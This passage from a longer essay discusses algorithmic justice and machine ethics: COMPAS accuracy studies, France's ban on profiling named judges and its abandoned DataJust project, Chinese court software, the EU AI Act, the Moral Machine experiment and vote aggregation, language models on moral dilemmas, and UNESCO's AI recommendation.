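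Much simpler methods may predict reoffending as well as COMPAS does. In her opinion in the Loomis case, Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. For *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had people recruited online predict reoffending from short descriptions of Broward County defendants. The majority answers from groups of participants were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions performed about as well. The participants also wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, even when the descriptions left out race, as one would expect from unequal base rates.

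equivant replied that Dressel and Farid had misdescribed the COMPAS model and had not tested their results on an independent sample. A more important limit is that the participants learned after each answer whether it was right, which judges almost never do. When Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated the experiment in 2020 without that feedback, people did worse than the algorithms. The comparison is therefore a poor argument for trusting intuition. It is a better argument against secrecy, because a court has little reason to accept a hidden formula if a public one with two facts in it predicts almost as well.

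A good prediction also has to change what judges do. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied a different tool, which Virginia introduced for sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were more lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend but whom many people consider less to blame, so the judges were not simply making errors. The Wisconsin court had similarly said that a sentence has purposes, such as just punishment, that a forecast of future crime cannot serve.

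In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial of another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin, comparing bail decisions made with and without its recommendations. The recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and following them automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own. The trial covered one tool in one county, so it does not show that COMPAS is useless in Broward County. A court could run the same kind of trial to find out whether its own score is worth the unequal errors.

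## Predictive justice in France and China

Predictive justice uses past cases and statistics to forecast or guide court decisions. COMPAS makes forecasts about defendants, but the same methods work on judges. In France, anyone who uses published rulings to show that a particular judge is harsher than her colleagues risks five years in prison. Chinese courts use software that looks for such judges and alerts their superiors. The contrast seems to reflect different values in the two legal systems.

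### The French ban on comparing judges

France decided in 2016 to put its court rulings online. That year a website called SupraLegem used rulings already available to show how often individual administrative judges rejected appeals, including appeals by foreigners facing deportation. Its developer, pommedeterresautee, recalls in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33* that a government mission led by the law professor Loïc Cadiet then identified the profiling of judges as the main danger of open rulings. The mission recommended transparency, light public supervision and certification for predictive tools, according to a ministry reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Parliament went much further than the mission on judges' names.

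Article 33 of France's 2019 justice reform (Journal officiel, 2019) makes court rulings free to read online. Courts remove the names of parties and third parties before publication, but leave in the names of judges and clerks unless publishing them would threaten someone's safety or privacy. Nobody may reuse the judges' and clerks' names with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their actual or presumed professional practices.

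Because the ban covers effects as well as purposes, a company that only wants to forecast compensation could break it if its software ends up comparing named judges, even if the comparison is accurate. The article doesn't mention software, so it would seem to apply even to a law student counting rulings by hand. It still allows comparisons between whole courts and forecasts that leave out judges' names.

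The maximum penalty, five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, is borrowed from the offence of collecting personal data unfairly. Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018) introduced the ban in *Amendement n° 1425* to prevent rankings that would show one judge to be more repressive than another, or to side more often with women than with men. The second example is a strange choice, because a judge who favours women is not impartial, and a man about to appear before that judge has a strong claim to know.

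Some members of parliament made a similar objection before the Conseil constitutionnel, which decides whether French laws comply with the constitution. They argued that better knowledge of judges' habits would help courts treat people equally. The council upheld the ban in March 2019. It accepted parliament's aim of preventing profiles that could lead to pressure on judges or to litigants choosing their court strategically, and found that the ban made no unjustified distinction between litigants.

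Pressure on judges is the stronger of these reasons, because a campaign could use a published ranking to single out the country's most lenient judge by name. Strategic choice of court is a weaker reason, because criminal defendants can rarely choose their court. A law firm with hundreds of cases in the same court already knows which judges are severe, so the ban withholds that knowledge from people who appear in court only once.

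Judges' unions wanted parliament to hide judges' names altogether. In a June 2025 letter, UNSA Services judiciaires and Union syndicale des magistrats (2025) warned that generative AI had increased the risks to judges' privacy, safety and independence. According to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the government then put anonymity into article 10 of a criminal justice bill to prevent profiling with such software.

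Deputies of both left and right opposed the article. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° 26*, cited the public interest in open court data, and Houlié (2026), in *Amendement n° 6*, argued that rulings without names would be harder to understand and analyse. In another amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, deputies objected that judges decide in the name of the French people and so cannot be anonymous. Bergantz, Margueritte and Vérien (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire*, record that the article lacked a majority in the Assembly and that negotiators from both houses left it out. The bill became law on 23 July 2026 (Ministère de la Justice, *Entrée en vigueur des dispositions pénales de la loi n° 2026-651*, 2026). French citizens can therefore still see which judge decided a case, but they may not compile statistics on that judge's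 decisions.

### DataJust

While parliament was protecting judges from comparison, the justice ministry was trying to make their decisions more alike. Different French courts can award very different compensation for the same injury. In 2017 the ministry proposed an official guide to typical amounts, free for victims, insurers, lawyers and judges. It planned to produce the guide with an algorithm called DataJust.

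The Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2020-356 du 27 mars 2020* (2020) gave the ministry two years to develop it using appeal rulings from 2017 to 2019. Officials could record victims' injuries, earnings, family ties and medical history, along with any criminal convictions. The courts removed the parties' names first, but victims had no right to object to the use of their data. Many lawyers were angry that the decree appeared during France's first Covid lockdown. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the ministry said the timing depended only on when the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, had finished examining the text.

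The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2021) challenged the decree before that court, which heard the case on 17 December 2021 and rejected the challenges at the end of the month. ActuIA reported that the ministry abandoned the project anyway two weeks later.

*DataJust* (2022), a set of slides from the Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau, the ministry's civil law department, explains what went wrong. A team of six lawyers and a data scientist tried to extract from each ruling the victim's injuries, the amounts claimed, offered and awarded, and the judge's reasons. They sorted the awards with the Dintilhac nomenclature, the standard French list of types of loss. Some rulings compensated losses not on the list, such as missed schooling. Others left out the victim's date of birth or the medical rating of the injury.

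The amounts awarded could also be misleading. Suppose a court values a victim's loss at €100,000 but finds her 25% to blame for the accident, so she receives €75,000. A program that learned from the final figure would undervalue the same injury in a victim who was not at fault, so the lawyers had to enter the full amount by hand. The department concluded that it could not guarantee reliable results with the technology of the time, because there were so many facts to extract and a limited number of rulings.

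Language models could now do much of that extraction, though they cannot recover a date of birth that the judge never wrote down. But whatever model is used, a guide built from averages can make awards consistent and still leave them unfair. If courts have undervalued a kind of pain for years, the guide will list the low figure as normal, judges will follow it, and their new rulings will keep the average low.

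The ministry didn't fully explain the experiment, and the deputy Patrick Hetzel asked what it had cost and why the ministry apparently wanted to keep data that its own decree required it to delete.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, had anticipated both French questions. In December 2018 its commission on the efficiency of justice adopted a non-binding ethical charter on AI in courts. The charter's five principles are respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and user control. An appendix sorts uses of AI by how much caution they need. Compensation scales may be used with considerable precautions, while the profiling of judges needs more study. The charter is more favourable to statistics that only the judge sees, but it rejects any system that would confine a judge's choices to what other judges have decided.

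### Software in Chinese courts

China's Supreme People's Court has tried to make judgments more consistent through case searches and software. Its guiding opinion of July 2020 requires judges to look for similar past cases in several situations, such as when no settled rule exists or when a superior asks for a search. The judge starts with the supreme court's guiding cases and works down through the higher courts to her own. She must follow a guiding case unless newer law conflicts with it, but she may treat other rulings as reference only. In 2024 the supreme court opened a database of selected cases and told judges to search it in every case.

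Shanghai's 206 system holds checklists of the evidence that each type of crime requires, and warns police, prosecutors and judges when a document is missing or two statements contradict each other. It is named after 6 February 2017, the date the central authorities commissioned it. Officials presented it as a protection against wrongful convictions. A Shanghai court first used it in a public hearing in January 2019, when it displayed evidence on screen as people in the courtroom mentioned it. The system also suggests similar cases, offers a reference sentence and estimates how dangerous a suspect is, functions that make it more like COMPAS than a checklist.

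Courts in China's Jiangsu province introduced a platform that checks a judge's conclusion by comparing the judgment with past ones. It warns the judge and the court's managers if the judgment departs too far from them. The quality of such warnings is uncertain. In *Automating Fairness?* (2021), Rachel Stern and colleagues found that the data behind Chinese court software were incomplete and the algorithms often untested.

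In December 2022 China's supreme court issued an opinion stating that AI may only assist judges and may not replace them, however far the technology advances. Judges can decline its help at any time and remain responsible for their judgments. The opinion also encourages courts to develop warnings about deviating judgments. This is formally consistent with the limit on AI, because a warning leaves the decision to the judge.

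It matters who receives the warning, because the software never overrules a judge but can help her superiors decide when to intervene. Under the supreme court's rules on supervision, a court president or division head may ask for a report on a case whose outcome could conflict with similar judgments. They may not change the result themselves, but they can send the case to the court's adjudication committee, a group of senior judges whose decision binds the judges who heard the case.

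Newer tools do more of the judge's work. In June 2024 the intermediate court in Shenzhen began using a language model for 85 steps of a case, from filing to drafting documents, and the supreme court launched its own legal model, Faxin, that November. The rule that AI only assists judges does not account for how much it influences them. A draft judgment probably influences a busy judge more than a list of precedents does, because she has to find a reason to change it.

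### What the EU AI Act adds

France must also apply the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sorts software mainly by its intended use. Software is high-risk if it helps a judge research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Purely administrative tools, such as a program that removes names from rulings, are not high-risk. If DataJust had advised judges on compensation, it would very likely have counted as high-risk.

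The Act requires makers of high-risk software to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A French court could therefore adopt such software before its maker has to meet these duties.

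A prohibition that has applied since February 2025 bars anyone from using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction depends solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. A program that flagged a man as a future burglar because of his age, debts and address would be illegal. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when verifiable facts already link that person to it. Software that police use to estimate the risk of reoffending is legal but classed as high-risk if it relies on more than profiling. COMPAS would be a borderline case because it combines a criminal record with facts about a person's life, and its legality might depend on what else the official considered.

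The Act permits software that flags unusual decisions more readily than the French ban suggests. Software that detects departures from earlier decision patterns can avoid the high-risk category if it does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The preamble gives the example of software that checks a teacher's marks after grading. But the exemption does not cover software that profiles people, and a tool that rated a named judge's work would probably do that.

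### A judge 30% above the average

A judge's sentences for burglary might average 13 months in a court where the average is 10. She may be severe, or she may only get harder cases. For example, every judge in the court, including her, might give 8 months for a first burglary and 18 for a repeat offence.

| | First burglaries | Repeat burglaries | Average sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court as a whole | 80% | 20% | 10 months |
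| This judge | 50% | 50% | 13 months |

A judge's sentences can be 30% above the average even if any of her colleagues would have given each defendant the same sentence. To find out whether that is true of a particular judge, someone has to compare her cases with her colleagues', and France and China differ over who may do so.

| | France | China |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer publishes the 30% figure with her name | A crime | No specific ban, but courts publish far fewer rulings than in 2020 |
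| A researcher compares courts without naming judges | Allowed | Allowed where the rulings are public |
| Software warns her superiors about a sentence | No such system, and the ban is an obstacle to building one from published rulings | Allowed and encouraged |
| A defendant says the sentence is out of line | May appeal and cite other rulings, but not a comparison of named judges | May cite similar cases, and the court must respond if one is a guiding case |

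The AI Act would not by itself forbid a French court to run the comparison. It would probably classify the software as high-risk, with duties that apply from December 2027, and leave the French ban to apply separately. That ban may not cover every internal check either, because the Conseil constitutionnel described it as covering names in rulings that courts have put online, and a court's own staffing records are a different source.

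If the judge really is severe, a French appeal court can shorten the sentences it finds excessive, one case at a time, but it will not see the pattern in the cases nobody appeals. The Chinese system is more likely to detect that pattern. It is also more likely to push her towards 10 months when 13 was right, because agreeing with the software takes less time than explaining an unusual sentence to a superior.

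### Different values or a different ranking

France and China both value the independence of judges and the uniformity of their decisions, but when these aims conflict, France gives more weight to the judge's freedom and China more to consistency and supervision. The French ministry spent nearly two years on software meant to make awards more uniform, and the members of parliament who challenged the ban did so in the name of equality. The Chinese supreme court insists that the judge decides, and bars her superiors from simply changing the result. Both countries also supervise judges, France through appeals and a disciplinary council. A relativist could argue that France values independence, China values uniformity, and no standard stands above both, but this fits the evidence badly.

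"Independence" means something different in each country, so ranking does not explain everything. The Chinese constitution protects the courts from interference by government bodies, organisations and individuals. This protects the court as an institution, under the leadership of the Communist Party, and allows a committee of senior judges to decide a case that one of their colleagues heard. In France, each judge is independent, even from her own superiors. A French judge who had to accept a committee's verdict on a trial it never attended would say that she had lost her independence altogether. On this point the two legal systems do seem to reflect different values.

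Some of the contrast may come from circumstances. A country worried about local corruption and uneven training has more reason to check its judges' decisions than one with a small, centrally trained profession, so two governments with the same priorities could write different rules. Less charitably, a government may also want to control its judges for political reasons, and a profession may want to avoid scrutiny.

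People within each country also disagree. French deputies were divided in 2026 over hiding judges' names, and Forteza and Belhamiti (2018) had pointed out in *Amendement n° CL721* that no European country hid them. American researchers routinely publish studies of named judges, which France would treat as a crime, so the disagreement is not between China and the West. A relativist has to explain which of the French deputies' positions is the French standard, and whether that standard would have changed if a few dozen deputies had voted the other way.

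Complete disagreement about values would show that none is universally accepted, but some could still be universally valid. Under any ranking of values that includes impartiality, it is hard to defend punishing a researcher who accurately shows that a judge favours one sex, or letting people who never heard the evidence decide a defendant's guilt.

Software that showed each judge her own 30% and told nobody else would reveal more about the two countries' priorities. It would remove the risks of public pressure and strategic choice of court, so if France refused to allow it, that would suggest the real aim was to shield judges from scrutiny. In China it would still give judges the information they need to be consistent, so if court managers insisted on receiving the alerts too, that would show they wanted control over judges as well as consistency.

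## The Moral Machine experiment

In France and China, legislators and senior judges decided what court software may do. Another way to find a rule for a machine is to ask the public, and the largest attempt to do this concerned self-driving cars. If such a car cannot avoid hitting someone, its software may have to determine whom. In 2016 researchers opened a website called the Moral Machine, where anyone could say what the car should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The accepted manuscript had the subtitle "40 Million Decisions and the Path to Universal Machine Ethics". The experiment tests whether people across the world want the same moral rule in a machine.

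### Thirteen accidents at a time

Visitors to the site saw a picture of a car whose brakes had failed and clicked on the outcome they thought was better. In one dilemma, the car could stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside. A session had 13 dilemmas. Each group of potential victims had one to five characters, drawn from 20 types such as a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal or a dog.

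The scenarios varied in nine features. Six described the characters: human or pet, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, and high or low in social status. The other three were whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare the characters.

Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis to measure how much each feature affected people's choices when many varied at once. The average effect of being young, for example, is the probability that visitors spare young characters minus the probability that they spare old ones, averaged over all combinations of the other features. The website set those at random, so they do not systematically favour either side.

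The following invented figures show the calculation for a child and a pensioner, with only the traffic signal varying. Each situation is equally common.

| Situation | Spare the child | Spare the pensioner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the child is crossing legally | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| There is no signal | 75% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Only the pensioner is crossing legally | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
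| Average effect of being young | | | 0.50 |

In the real data, the average effect of being young was 0.49, meaning that visitors spared the young about three times in four. The average is not enough to determine how many people hold this preference, because it would be the same if three-quarters of visitors always spared the young and the rest never did, or if every visitor spared them three-quarters of the time.

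### What visitors chose

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues suggest these preferences as building blocks for discussions of universal machine ethics. Visitors also tended to spare women, fit people, people of high status and pedestrians who were crossing legally. When the researchers compared single characters with an ordinary adult, a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman ranked highest, while criminals ranked below dogs but above cats.

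Almost half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. Men and women, older and younger people, and religious and non-religious people all leaned the same way on every feature, so older people also preferred to spare the young.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and respondents there had a much weaker preference for sparing the young and people of high status. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. Respondents there had stronger preferences for sparing the young, women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

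Some of these differences match known differences between societies. People in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the greater number, while people in collectivistic countries, where respect for elders matters more, favoured the young less. Respondents from countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters less equally. Those from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. The more a country's culture resembled that of the United States, the more its respondents' moral choices resembled those of American respondents, with a correlation of 0.49. Awad and colleagues do not claim to know what causes these patterns.

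The clusters differ mainly in the strength of each preference, rather than its direction. This is some evidence that the preferences are universally accepted, but it is less helpful to a programmer than it seems. Two countries may both prefer to save the young and to save more people. If a car must hit either one child or two pensioners, these preferences conflict, and the answer depends on their relative strength. A car that followed local preferences might have to change how it weighs them when it crossed from France, which is in the Southern cluster, to Germany, which is in the Western one.

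### Who took part

Respondents found the website themselves rather than being sampled at random. Most of those who described themselves were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and only 27% were women. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the country's population by age, sex, income and education, and only one of the weakest preferences changed direction or rank. This suggests that imbalances in those four traits had little effect on the American results, but the reweighting could not correct for respondents' interest in driverless cars or moral puzzles.

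People who go online to play a game about driverless cars are probably even less typical of the population in poorer countries than in richer ones. Players in different countries may also be more alike than their countries' general populations, in which case the experiment would exaggerate how much people around the world agree.

The dilemmas were also simpler than real accidents. Visitors knew for certain who would die and how old everyone was. A real car can only estimate these things, and in the rain it may not be able to tell a short adult from a teenager. Awad and colleagues admit that these assumptions are unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable.

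### The same ordering in 42 countries

The website also offered three older puzzles about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. In Switch, a bystander can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one worker. In Loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the worker there. In Footbridge, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man in front of it. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 people's answers to these puzzles.

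On average across countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Awad and colleagues think such a regular pattern more likely comes from basic features of human thinking than from culture. A later study, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, accepts that the order is universal but objects that the team gives no evidence for this explanation.

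The share of people who accepted a sacrifice varied widely, and was lower in countries with low relational mobility, where people find it hard to replace their friends and partners. Earlier research had found that people place less trust in someone who endorses such sacrifices, so expressing that opinion may be riskier where friends are hard to replace. If so, some of the variation reflects the social consequences of an answer as well as what people believe is right.

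This is the best evidence in the project for something universal, but the countries share only a ranking of three cases. A programmer can't work out from that ranking what to do in any of them, and people were almost evenly split on Footbridge. "Universal" also needs qualifying, since about a third of the respondents were young, college-educated men and none of the 42 countries is in Africa.

### When equal treatment is an option

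The car dilemmas did not let visitors say that a feature should not count. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave some people that option. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how programmers should set up self-driving cars. Some had to choose between, for example, killing men to save women and killing women to save men, while others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those with the third option chose equal treatment.

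Bigman and Gray also imagine the website making people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The combined answers might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude from them that the public wanted cars that discriminate by race.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues object to the wording of Bigman and Gray's questions. The first two options contained the word "kill", but the third, treating children and elderly people equally, did not, although it could just as well mean killing them indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality then fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. The main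 exception was that 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from their website. After making their 13 decisions, 585,531 visitors had used sliders to set how much each feature should matter, with the middle position treating both sides equally. They still favoured humans, greater numbers, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness and social status, the most common setting was the middle, although the same visitors had favoured people of high status in the dilemmas.

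These results show that most people do not want a car to consider gender, fitness or status, but the results differ on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose to treat children and elderly people equally, whereas the slider answers clearly favoured the young. Each slider started at a position the website had estimated from the visitor's own decisions, which may have drawn the answers towards that position. As with the polls on autonomous weapons, people's answers depend partly on how researchers ask the question.

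### The German rule

The German government had already rejected age as a criterion. Its transport minister appointed a commission of 14 people to write ethical rules for self-driving cars, which they published in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). A former constitutional judge chaired it, and the other members included a Catholic bishop, philosophers, lawyers, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the head of the consumer federation.

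Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, yet under the same rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These two provisions are hard to reconcile. The commission perhaps meant that a manufacturer may design cars to injure fewer people overall, but that a car may not sacrifice one particular person to save two others.

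Germany put much of this into its Autonomous Driving Act of 2021. According to the Library of Congress (2021), the Act requires an accident avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The law firm CMS notes in *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* that the Act does not explicitly prohibit counting lives.

| Choice | Moral Machine visitors | German rules |
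|---|---|---|
| Human or animal | Strongly favour the human | Human life comes first |
| More or fewer people | Strongly favour more | Left partly open |
| Young or old | Strongly favour the young | No distinction allowed |
| Woman or man | Favour the woman | No distinction allowed |

A serious argument for favouring the young is that a child who dies loses more years than a pensioner does and has had less chance to live. Age also differs from gender because everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old, so a rule that favours the young could benefit each person at some point. But people who are already old when the rule begins would face the added risk without having had the benefit. The rule would also imply that a person's claim to protection weakens with age, which is hard to accept from a state that owes all its citizens equal protection.

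The German position is therefore defensible even if most Germans would rather save the child. Awad and colleagues accept that governments need not follow the public on this, but they warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a car first sacrifices a child. A car can still slow down near a school without breaking the rule, because slowing down reflects the higher risk of a child running into the road, not a judgement that children's lives are worth more.

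### Turning choices into votes

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) wanted to use the website's data to make decisions. They argued that when people cannot agree on the correct ethical principles, a machine can combine their opinions instead. Their method has four steps.

1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of outcomes. They used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to the website, or about 14 per person.
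2. Fit a model of each voter's preferences. It gives a weight to each of 23 features, such as the number of girls or whether the victims are passengers, and adds up the weights to score any outcome.
3. Average all the voters' weights into a single model, because a car cannot consult a million models in a split second.
4. In an emergency, choose the available outcome with the highest score.

They also proved that, given a single model of this kind, all the common voting rules accept the outcome with the highest score as a winner. Much of the political choice of how to count votes has already been made by then, in the third step, as an invented example shows. A car can save either one child or two adults. Each voter gives a weight to every life saved and an extra weight to a child.

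| | Weight per life | Extra for a child | Score for one child | Score for two adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Voter 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Voter 3 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Two of the three voters would save the child, but the car saves the adults because the third voter's preference is much stronger. In this model, a wide gap between scores means that a voter would choose consistently, and the first two voters would save the child only about 58% of the time. Giving firm opinions more influence may be reasonable, but an ordinary election does not do so, and the voters never agreed to it.

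Averaging can also leave a minority with no influence, the danger named in the title of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). Suppose 80% of voters favour the young and 20% favour the old, all with equal strength. The car would then save the young person in every accident where only age differs, whereas a proportional rule would save the old person in one out of five.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaged model on 3,000 cases. When there were two outcomes, it picked the same one as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. This shows that averaging loses little information, but not that the choices were right, or even that they matched what the voters wanted. Each individual model was based on only about 14 answers, so it may be inaccurate. In a simulation with invented voters, models based on 30 answers each led to the correct winner 84.3% of the time.

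"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" acknowledges its limits and questions whether gender and profession should help determine who dies. It also reserves the vote for cases where every technical way out has failed and the law gives no answer. In Germany the law would therefore come first, and age, gender and fitness would have to be removed from the model. That would leave little more than the number of people, whether they are human, whether they are in the car and whether they are crossing legally.

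### From what people prefer to what a machine should do

Even a widely shared preference does not by itself show what a machine ought to do. If it did, a car should spare a dog over a criminal, and a country with more economic inequality would have more reason to build cars that spare the rich over the poor. People have offered two arguments for why common preferences should still guide machines.

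One approach treats the public's answers as evidence of what is right. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out when they combine enough people's answers. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) similarly looks for ways of combining opinions that come close to an approximate ethical truth. This works for random mistakes, since careless clicks in favour of the old are likely to be offset by careless clicks in favour of the young, but it does not remove a shared prejudice. Millions of visitors leaned towards saving people of high status, and adding more visitors would only have measured that bias more precisely.

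The other argument appeals to democratic legitimacy. Everyone who uses the road will bear the risk from these cars, so they should all have a say in how the cars behave, whether or not the majority is wise. Awad and colleagues argue that engineers and ethicists should not decide this alone. They add that an ethically perfect rule would be useless if the public rejected it and refused to use the cars.

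This is a good reason to consult the public, but responses to a website do not have the authority of a democratic vote. The site's visitors did not represent any electorate, hear opposing arguments or know that their clicks might guide a real car. Few of them were elderly, although the results would put elderly people at a disadvantage. A global average would also impose the preferences of some countries on others, and the world's internet users have no authority over traffic in Japan. Democracies also protect some rights from majorities, and these plausibly include the right not to count for less because of one's age or sex.

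The German process has a better claim to legitimacy, even though the commission was unelected. The commission published its reasons, parliament passed a law, and voters can press for a different one. Public preference should count most when every option respects everyone's equal standing. For instance, the public could reasonably decide whether passengers or pedestrians should bear more of the risk. Surveys can also show where people in different countries accept the same rule for different reasons, but they are much less suited to deciding whose life is worth more.

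### Language models and the dilemmas

Researchers now put the same dilemmas to language models. Karina Vida, Fabian Damken and Anne Lauscher tested several models on the Moral Machine in ten languages. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) reports that the answers were inconsistent across languages. A car that consulted such a model might therefore choose a different victim in the same accident depending on the language of the prompt. More recent work, such as *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), examines the effect of a model's size.

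*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested whether such differences reflect local values, so that a model answers in Arabic as Arabic speakers would. It used other moral problems, 13 models and six languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models' judgements changed substantially with the language, but the moral concepts behind them did not become correspondingly more local. The models generally matched human judgements best in English, even when the human judgements came from Chinese sources or from native speakers of each language.

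All 13 models had published weights and at most 70 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better. Even a model that reproduced each country's preferences perfectly would only be a cheaper way to find out what people prefer. It would reproduce the bias towards people of high status as well as the wish to save more lives, and someone would still have to decide which of these preferences a car should follow.

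## UNESCO's recommendation and the dispute over universal values

The Moral Machine measured preferences that many countries share, but a shared preference can still be wrong. Human rights are supposed to bind a government whatever its people prefer. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is the nearest thing to a worldwide AI standard that invokes human rights. All 193 states then in UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it on 23 November 2021.

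### What the governments agreed to

Experts nominated by governments negotiated the text online in two five-day sessions in April and June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) reports about 300 participants. CIDOB's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* mentions a public consultation with 611 people from more than 54 countries.

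The recommendation starts from human dignity, which it describes as the intrinsic and equal worth of every individual and the foundation of human rights. It makes both kinds of claim to universality, one about acceptance when it aims to be a "globally accepted" instrument, and one about validity when it calls human rights universal and inalienable. Its adoption is evidence only that governments accept it.

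The recommendation has no legal force. UNESCO's constitution obliges members to put a recommendation before their national authorities within a year, but not to follow it. The text says that AI systems "should not be used" for social scoring or mass surveillance, and it defines neither term. Some early coverage made this sound stricter than it is. UN News' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021) reported that the text "explicitly bans" both uses. In *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), the campaign group AlgorithmWatch still welcomed the passage, because the European Commission's draft AI Act had nothing as strong on mass surveillance.

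IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the states adopting the text included some known to use AI for such surveillance. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether those states signed insincerely or thought their own programmes were something else, such as crime prevention.

### A target and a sentence

Two questions show how much a universal standard can settle: whether a machine may choose a human target, and whether an algorithm's score may lengthen a prison sentence.

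The recommendation states that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", and another paragraph calls for "final human determination" in such cases. "As a rule" allows exceptions without naming any, and neither paragraph mentions weapons. A commander who authorised several attacks in a marked area without seeing the targets could claim to have made the final determination, though Asaro would disagree. The diplomats in Geneva also left open whether such authorisation is enough.

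The requirement of final human determination applies to sentencing because nobody can give back years spent in prison. A judge who reads a risk score and then passes sentence easily meets that requirement, but the paragraphs on transparency are harder to satisfy. According to them, opaque software may infringe the right to a fair trial, and people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision and put their case to someone able to correct it. Eric Loomis could check the facts that went into his COMPAS score but not how the formula weighed them. A court that followed the recommendation would have good reason to demand the formula or stop using the score at sentencing. It could still argue for some secrecy, because the recommendation lets officials balance transparency against other principles, such as privacy and security.

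### Advice, forums and departures

UNESCO has applied the recommendation mainly by advising governments. In December 2022 it launched a readiness assessment of whether a country has the laws, skills and institutions to govern AI, and a separate method for assessing the ethical impact of particular systems. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites UNESCO's figure of nearly 60 countries taking part, largely in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America. India released its assessment at an AI summit in New Delhi in 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment*.

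This work helps a ministry writing its first AI law, but it does little to restrain the armies with the most advanced weapons, because few of those armies belong to countries in those regions. A country could also do well on a readiness assessment even if its courts rely on a secret score, because the assessment examines general capacity.

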